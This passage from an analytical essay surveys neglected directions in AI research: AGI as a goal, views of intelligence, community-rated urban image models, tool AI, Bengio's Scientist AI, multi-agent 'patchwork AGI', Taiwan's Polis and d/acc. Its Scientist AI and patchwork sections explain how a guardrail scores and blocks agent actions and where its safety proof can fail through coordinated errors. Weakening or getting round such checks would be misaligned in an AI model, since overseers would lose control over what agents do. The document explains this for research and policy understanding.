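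Public ownership is also rare in the scenarios, except where governments take control for strategic reasons. Yet 82% of AAAI's respondents thought AGI should be publicly owned if private organisations develop it. They may not have thought much about how that would work, but an idea with so much support deserves at least one detailed scenario. Worlds in which Africa, India or Latin America leads in some important kind of AI are just as rare in these four studies. Other writers have filled some of the gaps, for example with scenarios about controllable "tool AI" and about d/acc, a strategy that favours defensive and decentralised technology.

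### The case for a short list

Scenario writers have good reasons to leave most futures out. Officials can prepare for perhaps five scenarios and would probably ignore a list of 243. They should pay most attention to futures that are likely, dangerous and possible to influence. Suppose two scenarios each have a 10% chance of happening. If preparing would prevent $1 trillion of damage in one and add $10 billion of benefits in the other, it is worth an expected $100 billion for the first and $1 billion for the second. A report with mostly unpleasant scenarios may therefore reflect good priorities.

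Events so far also support the focus on large neural models. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI 2027 team estimated that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after about 27 to 34 months. This is impressive for such an aggressive forecast, though the team was judging its own work, and being roughly right about the speed of progress doesn't guarantee that the political predictions will come true. A scenario in which neural networks stalled in 2025 would have been much less useful.

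Even a good detailed scenario will probably be wrong in some respect. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So the futures it omits can be more likely in total than the one it describes. But most of them will be small variations on the same scenario, and a plan for one variation may work quite well for the others.

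This defence is strongest when people are preparing for a future they can't do much to change. It is weaker when they are deciding which future to work towards, because a path's probability depends partly on how many people pursue it. Suppose a neglected method has a 1% chance of success with its present funding but would have a 20% chance if governments spent $5 billion on it. A forecaster should report 1%, but a research funder needs to know about the 20%. If the funder looks only at the forecast, the method will stay underfunded and the forecast will appear to have been right.

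Surveys could provide the missing number by asking conditional questions. LEAP already asks its experts what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. It could also ask how likely a particular symbolic or brain-inspired method would be to match the leading models on a specified test after five years of serious funding. The answers would be uncertain, and specialists might overrate their own methods. But if most of them still gave a method almost no chance, that would be good evidence that the field had considered it and found it unpromising. The panel could include experts in each method, along with people who tried it and gave up and are therefore the most likely to know why it failed.

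## How research goals and categories exclude possibilities

A survey can't reveal support for a method that is missing from its questions. Researchers can also exclude options earlier, when they decide what AI is for and how to describe the people and places it deals with. If an option doesn't fit the goal or the categories, no one compares it with the others, so it leaves no failed experiment or rejected proposal behind.

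### General intelligence as the goal

Many AI researchers and companies treat AGI as the field's ultimate goal. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal | News reports discuss AGI without defining it |
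| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can test | Researchers describe a model's ability to link objects with their context as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a political or ethical choice as purely technical | A definition of intelligence favours some abilities without giving a reason |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives favour a goal with too little merit | Developers chase top scores on benchmarks that poorly reflect real use |
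| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions | A company sells a "universal" system without saying what it should be able to do |
| Normalised exclusion | Communities and other disciplines have no say in the goals | Journalists report that AI will replace experts without asking the experts |

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI publicly defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. An advertising system might earn $100 billion without this versatility. A system that had it might earn nothing if running it cost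 more than a person's salary.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, are among the 33 people who wrote that last definition. People who disagree about the current paradigm can therefore agree on what AGI means without committing to building it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that researchers' definitions vary even more than companies' and describes AGI as a contested area of research.

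The illusion of consensus is a problem for public debate, but it doesn't explain well why the field has narrowed. Companies with different ideas of AGI would have reason to build different systems, yet companies have built very similar ones. Shared hardware and competition for the same customers are more likely explanations.

The goal lottery is more relevant, because companies can make a lot of money by automating work. Profit is some guide to what is worth building, since people usually pay for things they find useful, but it is a poor guide when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay, as with the vaccines in the economic models. To show that AGI is the wrong goal, critics would need to name a valuable purpose and show that working on it directly would achieve more than working on general systems.

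Generality debt is the most practical of the six traps. An inspector can test a lift at its maximum load, but no equivalent test exists for a chatbot that people may use for law, medicine or companionship. "Generality" can also mean several things, such as doing many tasks, handling unfamiliar data or accepting many kinds of input, so a developer can improve one of these and advertise progress on all of them.

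Still, general systems have often served particular purposes better than specialised ones. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, models trained to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised models on many language tasks. A hospital that had paid for a specialised text summariser just before then would probably have wasted its money. In such cases, pursuing generality made AI useful for more purposes.

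A shared goal can also coordinate work, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept in the case of climate change, but they don't think AI research needs one by default. They recommend many specific goals, a more even division of computing power among them, and a larger role for other disciplines and affected communities. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal but defining it better. They reject this because people often embrace AGI to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word encourages hype.

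If the field does want a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is even vaguer than AGI, so it fails their own test of specificity. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human-like generality as a goal, partly because it holds that human intelligence isn't truly general, and proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence instead. That would leave more room for specialised systems, but the field would still have one overall goal.

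### One intelligence or many

How much a single goal excludes depends partly on whether intelligence is a single thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between two views that researchers often hold without saying so. Intelligence realists believe intelligence is one universal capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Intelligence pluralists believe it is many capacities, each tied to a particular environment, with no common scale.

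A well-known realist definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent's intelligence as

Υ = Σ wᵢ × Vᵢ

Here Vᵢ measures how well the agent achieves goals in environment i, and wᵢ is the weight of that environment. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled, a method that would work badly in a forest full of obstacles. Suppose an ant scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.2 in the forest, while an animal that navigates by landmarks scores 0.5 and 0.7. With weights of 0.7 for the desert and 0.3 for the forest, the ant has the higher total, 0.69 against 0.56. If the weights are reversed, the other animal has the higher total, 0.64 against 0.41.

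A realist would look for a principled way to set the weights. A pluralist would reply that the ranking only reflects somebody's choice of which environments matter. The two views also lead to different research and policy:

| Subject | Realist approach | Pluralist approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | One score across many subjects | Separate tests, for instance of physical common sense or understanding other minds |
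| Models | One general design | Designs for particular kinds of thinking |
| A model's failures | Missing parts that more training or engineering can add | Signs that the model works in a fundamentally different way |
| Main risk | A superintelligent system with its own goals | Different harms in different settings, such as bias in criminal justice |
| Regulation | Rules based on a model's general capabilities | Rules based on how people use it |

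Most researchers are somewhere in between. Someone might believe in a universal capacity and still use separate tests because nobody has a good way to measure that capacity. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that if pluralism counts every successful adaptation as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. Pluralism also makes it harder to judge how dangerous a system is, since it rules out comparing the system's intelligence with people's.

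Benchmark scores provide some evidence about which view is right. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a method for finding hidden abilities that could explain a set of scores. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. In people, one factor usually accounts for 40–60%.

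Part of this pattern arises because newer models do better at almost everything. Their scores would rise together even if developers improved each ability separately, just as taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. To see how the pattern changed, Krakauer compared models within each of two periods. The main factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline.

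The choice of models and tests also affects which factors researchers find. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and another in which a single general factor explained 66% of the variation.

Epoch AI considers two possible reasons for the correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they improve together because companies pay to improve everything their customers want. The scores of Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 gave slight evidence for a contingent world. Those models were unusually good at acting as agents but not at advanced mathematics, which matched Anthropic's priorities at the time. Later Claude models are much better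 at mathematics, but that could happen in either world.

This difference matters for neglected uses of AI. In the deep world, a better general model would also be better at teaching in a minority language. In the contingent world, it would get better at that only if somebody paid for it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual they have not trained on, but outsiders don't know enough about the training data to choose such a test.

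### Stories about AI risk

Beliefs about what AI will become also affect which policies people consider. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined one text from each of three groups:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster technological progress and less regulation
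- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is mainly concerned with harm to marginalised communities

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR, looking at their visions of the future, social values, views of science and technology, and assumptions about how much control people have. They found that all three texts present AI's course as fixed unless people adopt the author's own remedy. MIRI wants an internationally agreed "off switch", Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants communities to help direct research and refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such accounts leave little room for more flexible policies, such as small trials that governments revise as they learn.

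"Fixed" is too strong. "The patient will die without surgery" is a conditional prediction, and it may be true. DAIR also says explicitly that people can reshape or reject AI. A fairer criticism is that the texts consider so few remedies, though manifestos rarely include a balanced list of them.

Three texts can't represent everyone in these groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in government documents. For example, a 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models needed oversight, as if more computation always meant more danger. But Oldenburg and Papyshev don't show that any of the three texts changed a policy, and they say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. They also describe the UK's AI Security Institute as working on both catastrophic risks and present harms, so accepting one story need not mean excluding the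 other.

Their preferred approach relies on pilot projects, monitoring and compensation for harm. It works best for mistakes that society can survive and learn from. They acknowledge that their comparison with nuclear safety, which improved after accidents, may not hold for AI.

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract from present harms. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared this concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which describes three experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, reported that awareness of present harms persisted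 even after people saw apocalyptic warnings.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the distraction argument, at least for the public. It is weaker evidence about research budgets, because money spent on one concern can't be spent on another. *WHO and artificial intelligence* adds that academic and public debate mostly repeats "strong" narratives about human-like or revolutionary AI, instead of "weak" ones about specific applications. Useful specialised tools may therefore get little attention from any side of the debate, much as they do in the scenarios.

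### Ontological flattening

Even developers with a good goal have to decide what their system will record. Mushkani calls these decisions the system's ontology. They determine which things exist as far as the system is concerned, how they relate and what counts as evidence. "Ontological flattening" occurs when four conditions hold:

1. A concept depends on context or history, or people disagree about it.
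2. An AI system turns the concept into a fixed category, measurement or target.
3. The process erases disagreement, uncertainty or context, or treats it as noise.
4. The people affected have no real power to challenge or revise the choice.

Flattening differs from bias because it comes from using a single label where people's experiences differ. If a model wrongly labels streets in poor districts as unsafe, better data may correct that bias. But a large police presence might make a street feel safe to one resident and threatening to another, so a single label would misrepresent somebody however accurate the data was.

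Mushkani illustrates this with three projects in Montreal. The first, *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), was a two-year collaboration with 30 community organisations to improve an image generator's pictures of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. They then merged, ranked and voted on these to narrow them to 35 criteria and finally to six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

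Eighteen people then compared pairs of images. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria and moved a slider between −1 (a strong preference for the left image) and +1 (a strong preference for the right). They made 37,710 comparisons covering 13,462 images, including 2,200 comparisons for testing the retrained model.

The training method needed one preferred image from each pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across the criteria. Suppose someone rates a pair −1 for accessibility because only the left image has a ramp, and +0.1 for both comfort and invitingness because the right image has slightly nicer benches. The right image wins two criteria to one, so the model learns to prefer the image without the ramp, even though the average rating of −0.27 favours the left image.

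In the test, participants preferred the retrained model about 700 times and the original about 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. When they had a preference, they chose the retrained model roughly 70% of the time. Its pictures had clearer walkways and seating but didn't consistently include ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. Majority voting may have contributed to these omissions, but the original model may also have been bad at drawing such details. Training on each criterion separately and comparing the results would help distinguish these explanations.

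Mushkani's dissertation, *The urban right to AI* (2026), treats neutral ratings as information because they may reflect ambiguity, trade-offs or conflicting values. Some may only mean that two images looked alike. The dataset keeps neutral ratings, but they were not used in training. They were less common when people, rather than GPT-4o, had written the instructions for the images.

The project clearly meets the first two conditions for flattening and partly meets the third. Whether it meets the fourth is doubtful, because residents chose the six criteria, although the researchers seem to have chosen the voting rule.

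For the second project, Mushkani and Koseki (2025), in *Street review*, interviewed 28 residents, 12 of whom rated 60 locations on 20 streets. The researchers trained a model on these ratings and applied it to about 45,000 street photographs. In the residents' ratings, inclusivity correlated about equally with accessibility (0.55) and attractiveness (0.54). In the model's predictions, it correlated less with accessibility (0.51) than with attractiveness (0.64). A planner who relied on the model might therefore favour attractive streets over ones that everybody can use. However, the model's figures come from a different set of photographs, so the streets themselves may explain some of the difference. Only two of the people interviewed had impaired mobility, yet the model predicts scores for that whole group.

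The third project tested whether AI models describe streets as residents do. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, Mushkani (2025) asked 12 people to describe 100 scenes under 30 headings, then compared their answers with those of seven models from 2025. The best model scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models generally did better on visible features, such as vegetation, and on questions where people agreed with each other.

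Each scene had only 2.3 completed forms on average. Where people could select several answers, the "consensus" included every answer chosen by at least half of them, so with two people, one person's choice was enough. A low score may therefore mean only that a model disagreed with one resident. A follow-up paper, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), argues that such benchmarks should account for how much people agree.

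All three projects are small, come from one city and are Mushkani's own work. Mushkani acknowledges choosing them because they suited the theme, so they can illustrate flattening but not show how common it is in AI.

### Simplification and the power to revise it

Every AI system has to simplify. Rating all 37,710 pairs of images on all 634 concepts would have taken nearly 24 million ratings, or about 1.3 million per person. Participants in a trial found even six criteria at once too difficult. Mushkani accepts simplification if developers limit its scope, explain their reasons, record dissent and let the people affected appeal or revise it. A city could meet these conditions more easily by using the image generator to start a discussion about a new park than by using it to choose the final design.

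The conditions are about power as well as variety. An image generator that offers twenty different parks has outcome pluralism. If residents can also change what counts as an accessible park, or stop the city from using the tool, there is procedural pluralism too. Mushkani distinguishes several degrees of this power. Consultation lets people speak, and a company can hold many workshops without giving them any more power than that. Co-design lets them influence the categories, a veto lets them stop a release, and a right of appeal obliges a named person to answer their objections.

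Mushkani suggests keeping a separate preference score for each criterion, reporting how often people were neutral, and letting community partners decide whether to publish maps of inclusivity. These measures take time and money, and nobody has yet shown that they lead to better decisions. They can also burden the people they are meant to help, especially if participation is unpaid.

Procedural pluralism is much harder for a general model with a billion users, who would never agree on what makes a street safe. A tool for one city has fewer people to consult, and they are easier to identify. This is a reason to want some local systems even if general models are more capable. A city could also adapt an open-weight general model and let residents decide which categories the local version uses.

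## Alternative paths for AI that receive little attention

People who dislike the current direction of AI have proposed many alternatives. Some have hundreds of millions of dollars in funding, and others exist mainly as scenarios. A path counts as neglected only if it is feasible and valuable as well as little studied, so we need to examine what people have built and why each path might fail.

### Services and tools

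An AI agent chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal, while a tool gives a person information and leaves the action to them. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky's influential account of the difference. Both can start by calculating which action would best achieve some result, but the tool then displays the calculation, while the agent performs the action. A map application that suggests a route is a tool, and a self-driving car that follows the route is an agent.

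*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends this idea from single tools to an economy of them. Its model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), consists of AI systems that perform bounded tasks such as translation or engineering design. One of those tasks is developing new services, so if somebody needs a service that doesn't exist, existing services design, train and test it. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general intelligence could, without any of them needing a broad goal of its own. Drexler warns that they could also empower criminals, produce addictive applications and help people build dangerous agents.

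In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The description was partly right, since AI companies do sell services and use AI to develop more AI. But a few general models now provide most of those services, and companies increasingly sell them as agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after GPT-4 came out, Drexler applied the model to language models and still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

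The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, has published a scenario in which controllable tools deliver many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it using interviews and feedback from 13 people, including researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nearly all the experts they interviewed, whom Foresight had chosen, preferred this future, at least in the near term. The project's organisers said that people mostly saw tools as an interim solution. One reader noted that only one of 39 respondents to a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents.

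Gwern's main objection is that agents will outcompete tools because people slow tools down. Suppose that an AI system takes 50 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If developers make the AI 100 times faster, the total falls from 60 minutes to 10.5. An agent that needed no approval would take 30 seconds, so it would be 21 times as fast as the tool.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This doesn't show that the agent would be as safe. The argument is also weaker for language models, which acquire much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without taking actions.

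The economic argument has held up better, since companies that sold chatbots in 2023 now compete to sell agents that work for hours or days without supervision. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow this shift. Tools therefore have the best chance in places like hospitals and courts, where the law may require a person to take responsibility for each decision and customers are paying partly for the ten-minute check.

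### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed technical proposal for AI without goals. It describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

The system would consider every plausible theory, not only the most likely one. Suppose that a theory with a 60% probability implies that a new chemical is harmless, while another with a 40% probability implies a 10% chance of serious harm. A system that relied only on the leading theory would report no risk. Averaging over both gives a 0.4 × 10% = 4% chance of serious harm, which might be enough to stop a factory from using the chemical.

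Bengio and his colleagues want scientists to use the system for research, and AI developers to use it when they build more advanced systems. They also want to use it as a guardrail that checks what AI agents propose to do. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how the guardrail version would work:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If a character in a story pleads not to be switched off, the data records that somebody wrote this. The model then has to explain the plea, whereas an ordinary language model learns to produce similar ones.
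2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability of a statement given the data. Nobody rewards it for what happens after people act on its predictions, so it has no direct incentive to influence them.
3. Ordinary code compares the risk of harm from an action with the risk from doing nothing, and blocks the action if the difference is too large.

The comparison in the last step uses odds. If the chance of harm is 0.1% when the system does nothing and 1% when it acts, the excess risk is

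ln[(0.01 / 0.99) / (0.001 / 0.999)] ≈ 2.3,

which means that acting makes the odds of harm about ten times higher. A cautious operator could set the threshold at 1, which allows the odds to rise only about 2.7-fold, and the system would block this action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if certain assumptions hold. Intuitively, a Predictor could cause a catastrophe only by making coordinated errors that underestimate harm across many separate answers. If it had to get 20 answers wrong, and each error had an independent 10% probability, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But a single flaw that affected all the answers could raise the chance to 10%. The proof is therefore reassuring only if coordinated errors are rare, an assumption the paper supports with arguments rather than tests on a large model.

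The paper also gives requirements for the first step, separating facts from claims, but no finished algorithm. This could be the hardest part, since much of what people know about the world comes from other people's claims. The proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing the Predictor, for example by making it the planner inside an agent.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Two months later, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) put its total funding at more than $35 million. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 LawZero had roughly 40 staff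 and hoped to have 100 within a year. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

This is a little over US$200 million, or about two days of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2026. It is still far more than most alternatives have received, and should pay for a serious test. LawZero was only starting to work at scale that summer. When Nvidia donated computing resources in July, LawZero (2026) said they would be essential for training and evaluating the core components. LawZero's *Research* page includes theoretical work on Scientist AI and an experiment on whether existing open-weight models can detect when someone has interfered with their internal calculations.

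LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail for other companies' models, though staff told Patriquin it might eventually build a complete alternative to ChatGPT. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent might propose a software patch and Scientist AI would forecast the consequences before other controls allow or block it. This partly answers Gwern, because an automatic guardrail adds much less delay than a human check, but it would also mean that Scientist AI assists the agents it was meant to replace.

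### General ability spread over many systems

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes "patchwork AGI", in which a network of systems might collectively do everything a person can do, even if none of its members could alone. Most discussion of AGI assumes instead that one system will be able to do everything.

In one example, several agents produce a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them, and the first combines the results. Standard protocols for communication between agents make this easier, because a company can add a new specialist agent without redesigning the rest. Specialists also save money, since a cheap model is good enough for many tasks. Stanford's Virtual Lab already works in roughly this way, with one agent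 coordinating others that use specialised programs for predicting and designing proteins.

Patchwork AGI would be hard to regulate. A government can test a single powerful model before its release, but a network of agents might acquire a new ability overnight when somebody introduces a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend that agents trade with each other in controlled markets, and that people check code and payments before either affects the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent markets by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the human economy.

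Tomašev and colleagues believe that the patchwork hypothesis has received "far less attention" than the idea of a single AGI. They are mainly criticizing safety research. Developers have many commercial reasons to build teams of agents, and leading researchers take the idea seriously. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), whose authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further and treats the growth of intelligence as inherently social, even within a single model that reasons by simulating a debate.

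The best reason for doubt is that teams of agents often perform worse than one good agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. On a financial task that divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, a team of independent agents did 70% worse.

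Teams lose information whenever one agent has to summarise its work for another. Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time. It completes the whole task 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If handing over the work lowers the success rate of each step to 93%, the team succeeds only 48% of the time. A coordinator can catch some of these errors. In the experiments, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator.

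Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than 45% of a task correctly. As models improve, they will pass 45% on more tasks, so the case for teams of agents may weaken. The statistical model behind this result explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

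*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a similar result for customer service, where a single agent did better than a team of agents at every level of ability tested and cost much less. But the team was handicapped because its planner couldn't see the specifications of the tools another agent was using, and only 25% of the planner's orders to change the database were carried out as issued.

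These experiments also omit one of the best reasons to have a network. A hospital, a bank and a tax office can't give all their data to one agent, however capable, so their systems will have to communicate. Such a network could still have little technical variety. Tomašev and colleagues note that its agents might be copies of one model, which would make them easier to coordinate but also likely to make the same mistakes.

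### Digital plurality and Taiwan

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, object to the purpose of mainstream AI more than to its methods. They argue that the major laboratories are committed to competing with human abilities, making machines autonomous, and centralising money and decisions. As an example of centralisation, they cite Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They accept that transformers are useful but want people to apply them differently.

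Their alternative, "digital plurality", also has three commitments. Technology should complement people, let them take part in setting its goals, and consist of many approaches that inform each other. They deliberately don't recommend one design because they think choosing a single correct path would repeat the mistake they criticise. This makes the proposal hard to test. Wikipedia, open-source software and worker-owned data cooperatives could all count as successes, and it isn't clear what would count as a failure.

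Taiwan's digital democracy is their most concrete example. In 2015, the government used a website called Polis to help decide how to regulate Uber. Participants wrote short statements and voted on each other's, but they couldn't reply, which left little room for arguments. Software grouped people who voted alike and looked for statements that every group supported.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how this differs from majority voting. Suppose that 80 participants belong to one group and 20 to another:

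| Statement | Support in large group | Support in small group | Total support | Product of the two groups' support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement A would win a simple vote, but Polis would rank B much higher because both groups like it. In the Uber case, taxi drivers and Uber's supporters agreed on points such as insurance and safety, and the government used these in its new rules.

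Taiwan tried a different method in 2024 to deal with fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and about 450 of them discussed the problem online in small groups. Parliament passed a law against such advertisements a few months later. Random invitations should produce a more representative group than an open website, though people still chose whether to accept.

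These examples show that a government can use software to find agreement on a contentious subject, but not that digital plurality could replace large AI models. Polis helps people decide what they want and doesn't diagnose diseases or write programs. Taiwan's government was also free to ignore the results, and it used the original process less after the first few years.

AI companies have borrowed from this approach on a small scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth co-founded, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to study democratic ways of setting such rules. A million dollars is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, and both companies kept control of what they did with the answers.

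### Defensive technology and d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in 2023 as a way to continue technological progress while reducing its dangers. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. Supporters want to speed up the development of technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power over them, such as encryption, secure computer chips and air filters that remove viruses.

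One finished example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires, and each program running on it can use only the resources it has explicit permission for. In a test by the US military's research agency, professional hackers failed to take control of a drone protected by seL4. A similar design could limit the damage from a hijacked AI agent.

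Foresight's second scenario describes a society organised around d/acc, with local energy, food and medical production. Its contributors include Buterin and Glen Weyl, who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*. A reader of Foresight Institute's announcement objected that batteries are far too expensive to store several days' electricity and that growing food indoors under artificial light is inefficient. The objection applies more widely, because small local systems usually lack economies of scale. A community might accept higher costs for protection against rare disasters, but poor communities could afford less of that protection.

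The same technology can often help attackers too. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether that is the software's owner or a criminal. Defenders have an advantage because they can inspect their own code, but they also have to persuade millions of users to install the repair.

A meaningful total for d/acc spending is hard to give because the figure would be enormous if it included all vaccines and computer security, but small if it included only projects that use the name. Foresight has offered $3–5 million a year in grants for secure AI and neurotechnology, which gives some idea of the smaller figure. Many of these defences are public goods, like Acemoglu's alternatives. A shop that cleans its air helps stop its customers from spreading infections elsewhere, but it can't charge for that benefit.

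### Other technical foundations

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model suggested new points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program worked out what followed from them. The symbolic program made only valid deductions, so a bad suggestion from the language model couldn't make a proof invalid.

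The case for a special design soon weakened. In 2024, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems, after people translated them into a formal language. A year later, a general Google model solved five of six by reasoning in ordinary English. Logic has remained important, as some researchers expected, but mostly as a tool for large neural models.

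A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. A robot could use one to compare several ways of picking up a cup before trying any of them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that predicting text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. He favours a network that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, so it doesn't have to predict details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. In 2025, his group at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. The model could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were absent from its training data.

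LeCun later left Meta to start a company, which raised about $1 billion in 2026, so investors haven't overlooked world models. These models are also usually built on transformers and run on the same chips as language models. The main doubt is whether they need a separate research programme, since a large general model trained on enough video might learn the same things.

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. Their artificial neurons send signals only when something changes, and they keep memory close to the circuits that use it. If only 5% of the neurons are active, the chip can skip most of the computation. Intel's Hala Point, built in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts, about as much as an electric kettle.

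The efficiency of neuromorphic chips is much less useful for today's models, because nearly every number in their matrix multiplications matters. Networks that communicate in brief signals are also harder to train with backpropagation. Neuromorphic chips are therefore a clear case of Hooker's hardware lottery, but losing that lottery doesn't prove that they would have been better. They might do best in hearing aids, sensors and small robots, where saving power is more important than matching a leading chatbot.

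Whole brain emulation would require researchers to scan a brain and map its connections before simulating it. In 2024, an international team finished a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many.

A map of the wiring may not be enough either. In 1986, scientists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons, but they still can't fully reproduce its behaviour on a computer. The map didn't give the strength of each connection or show how the connections change as the worm learns. Cheaper scanning and better AI for analysing the images could speed up the work, so the old objections need regular review. But it's hard to raise money for a method that might take decades when AI models improve every few months.

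### Public and community-owned AI

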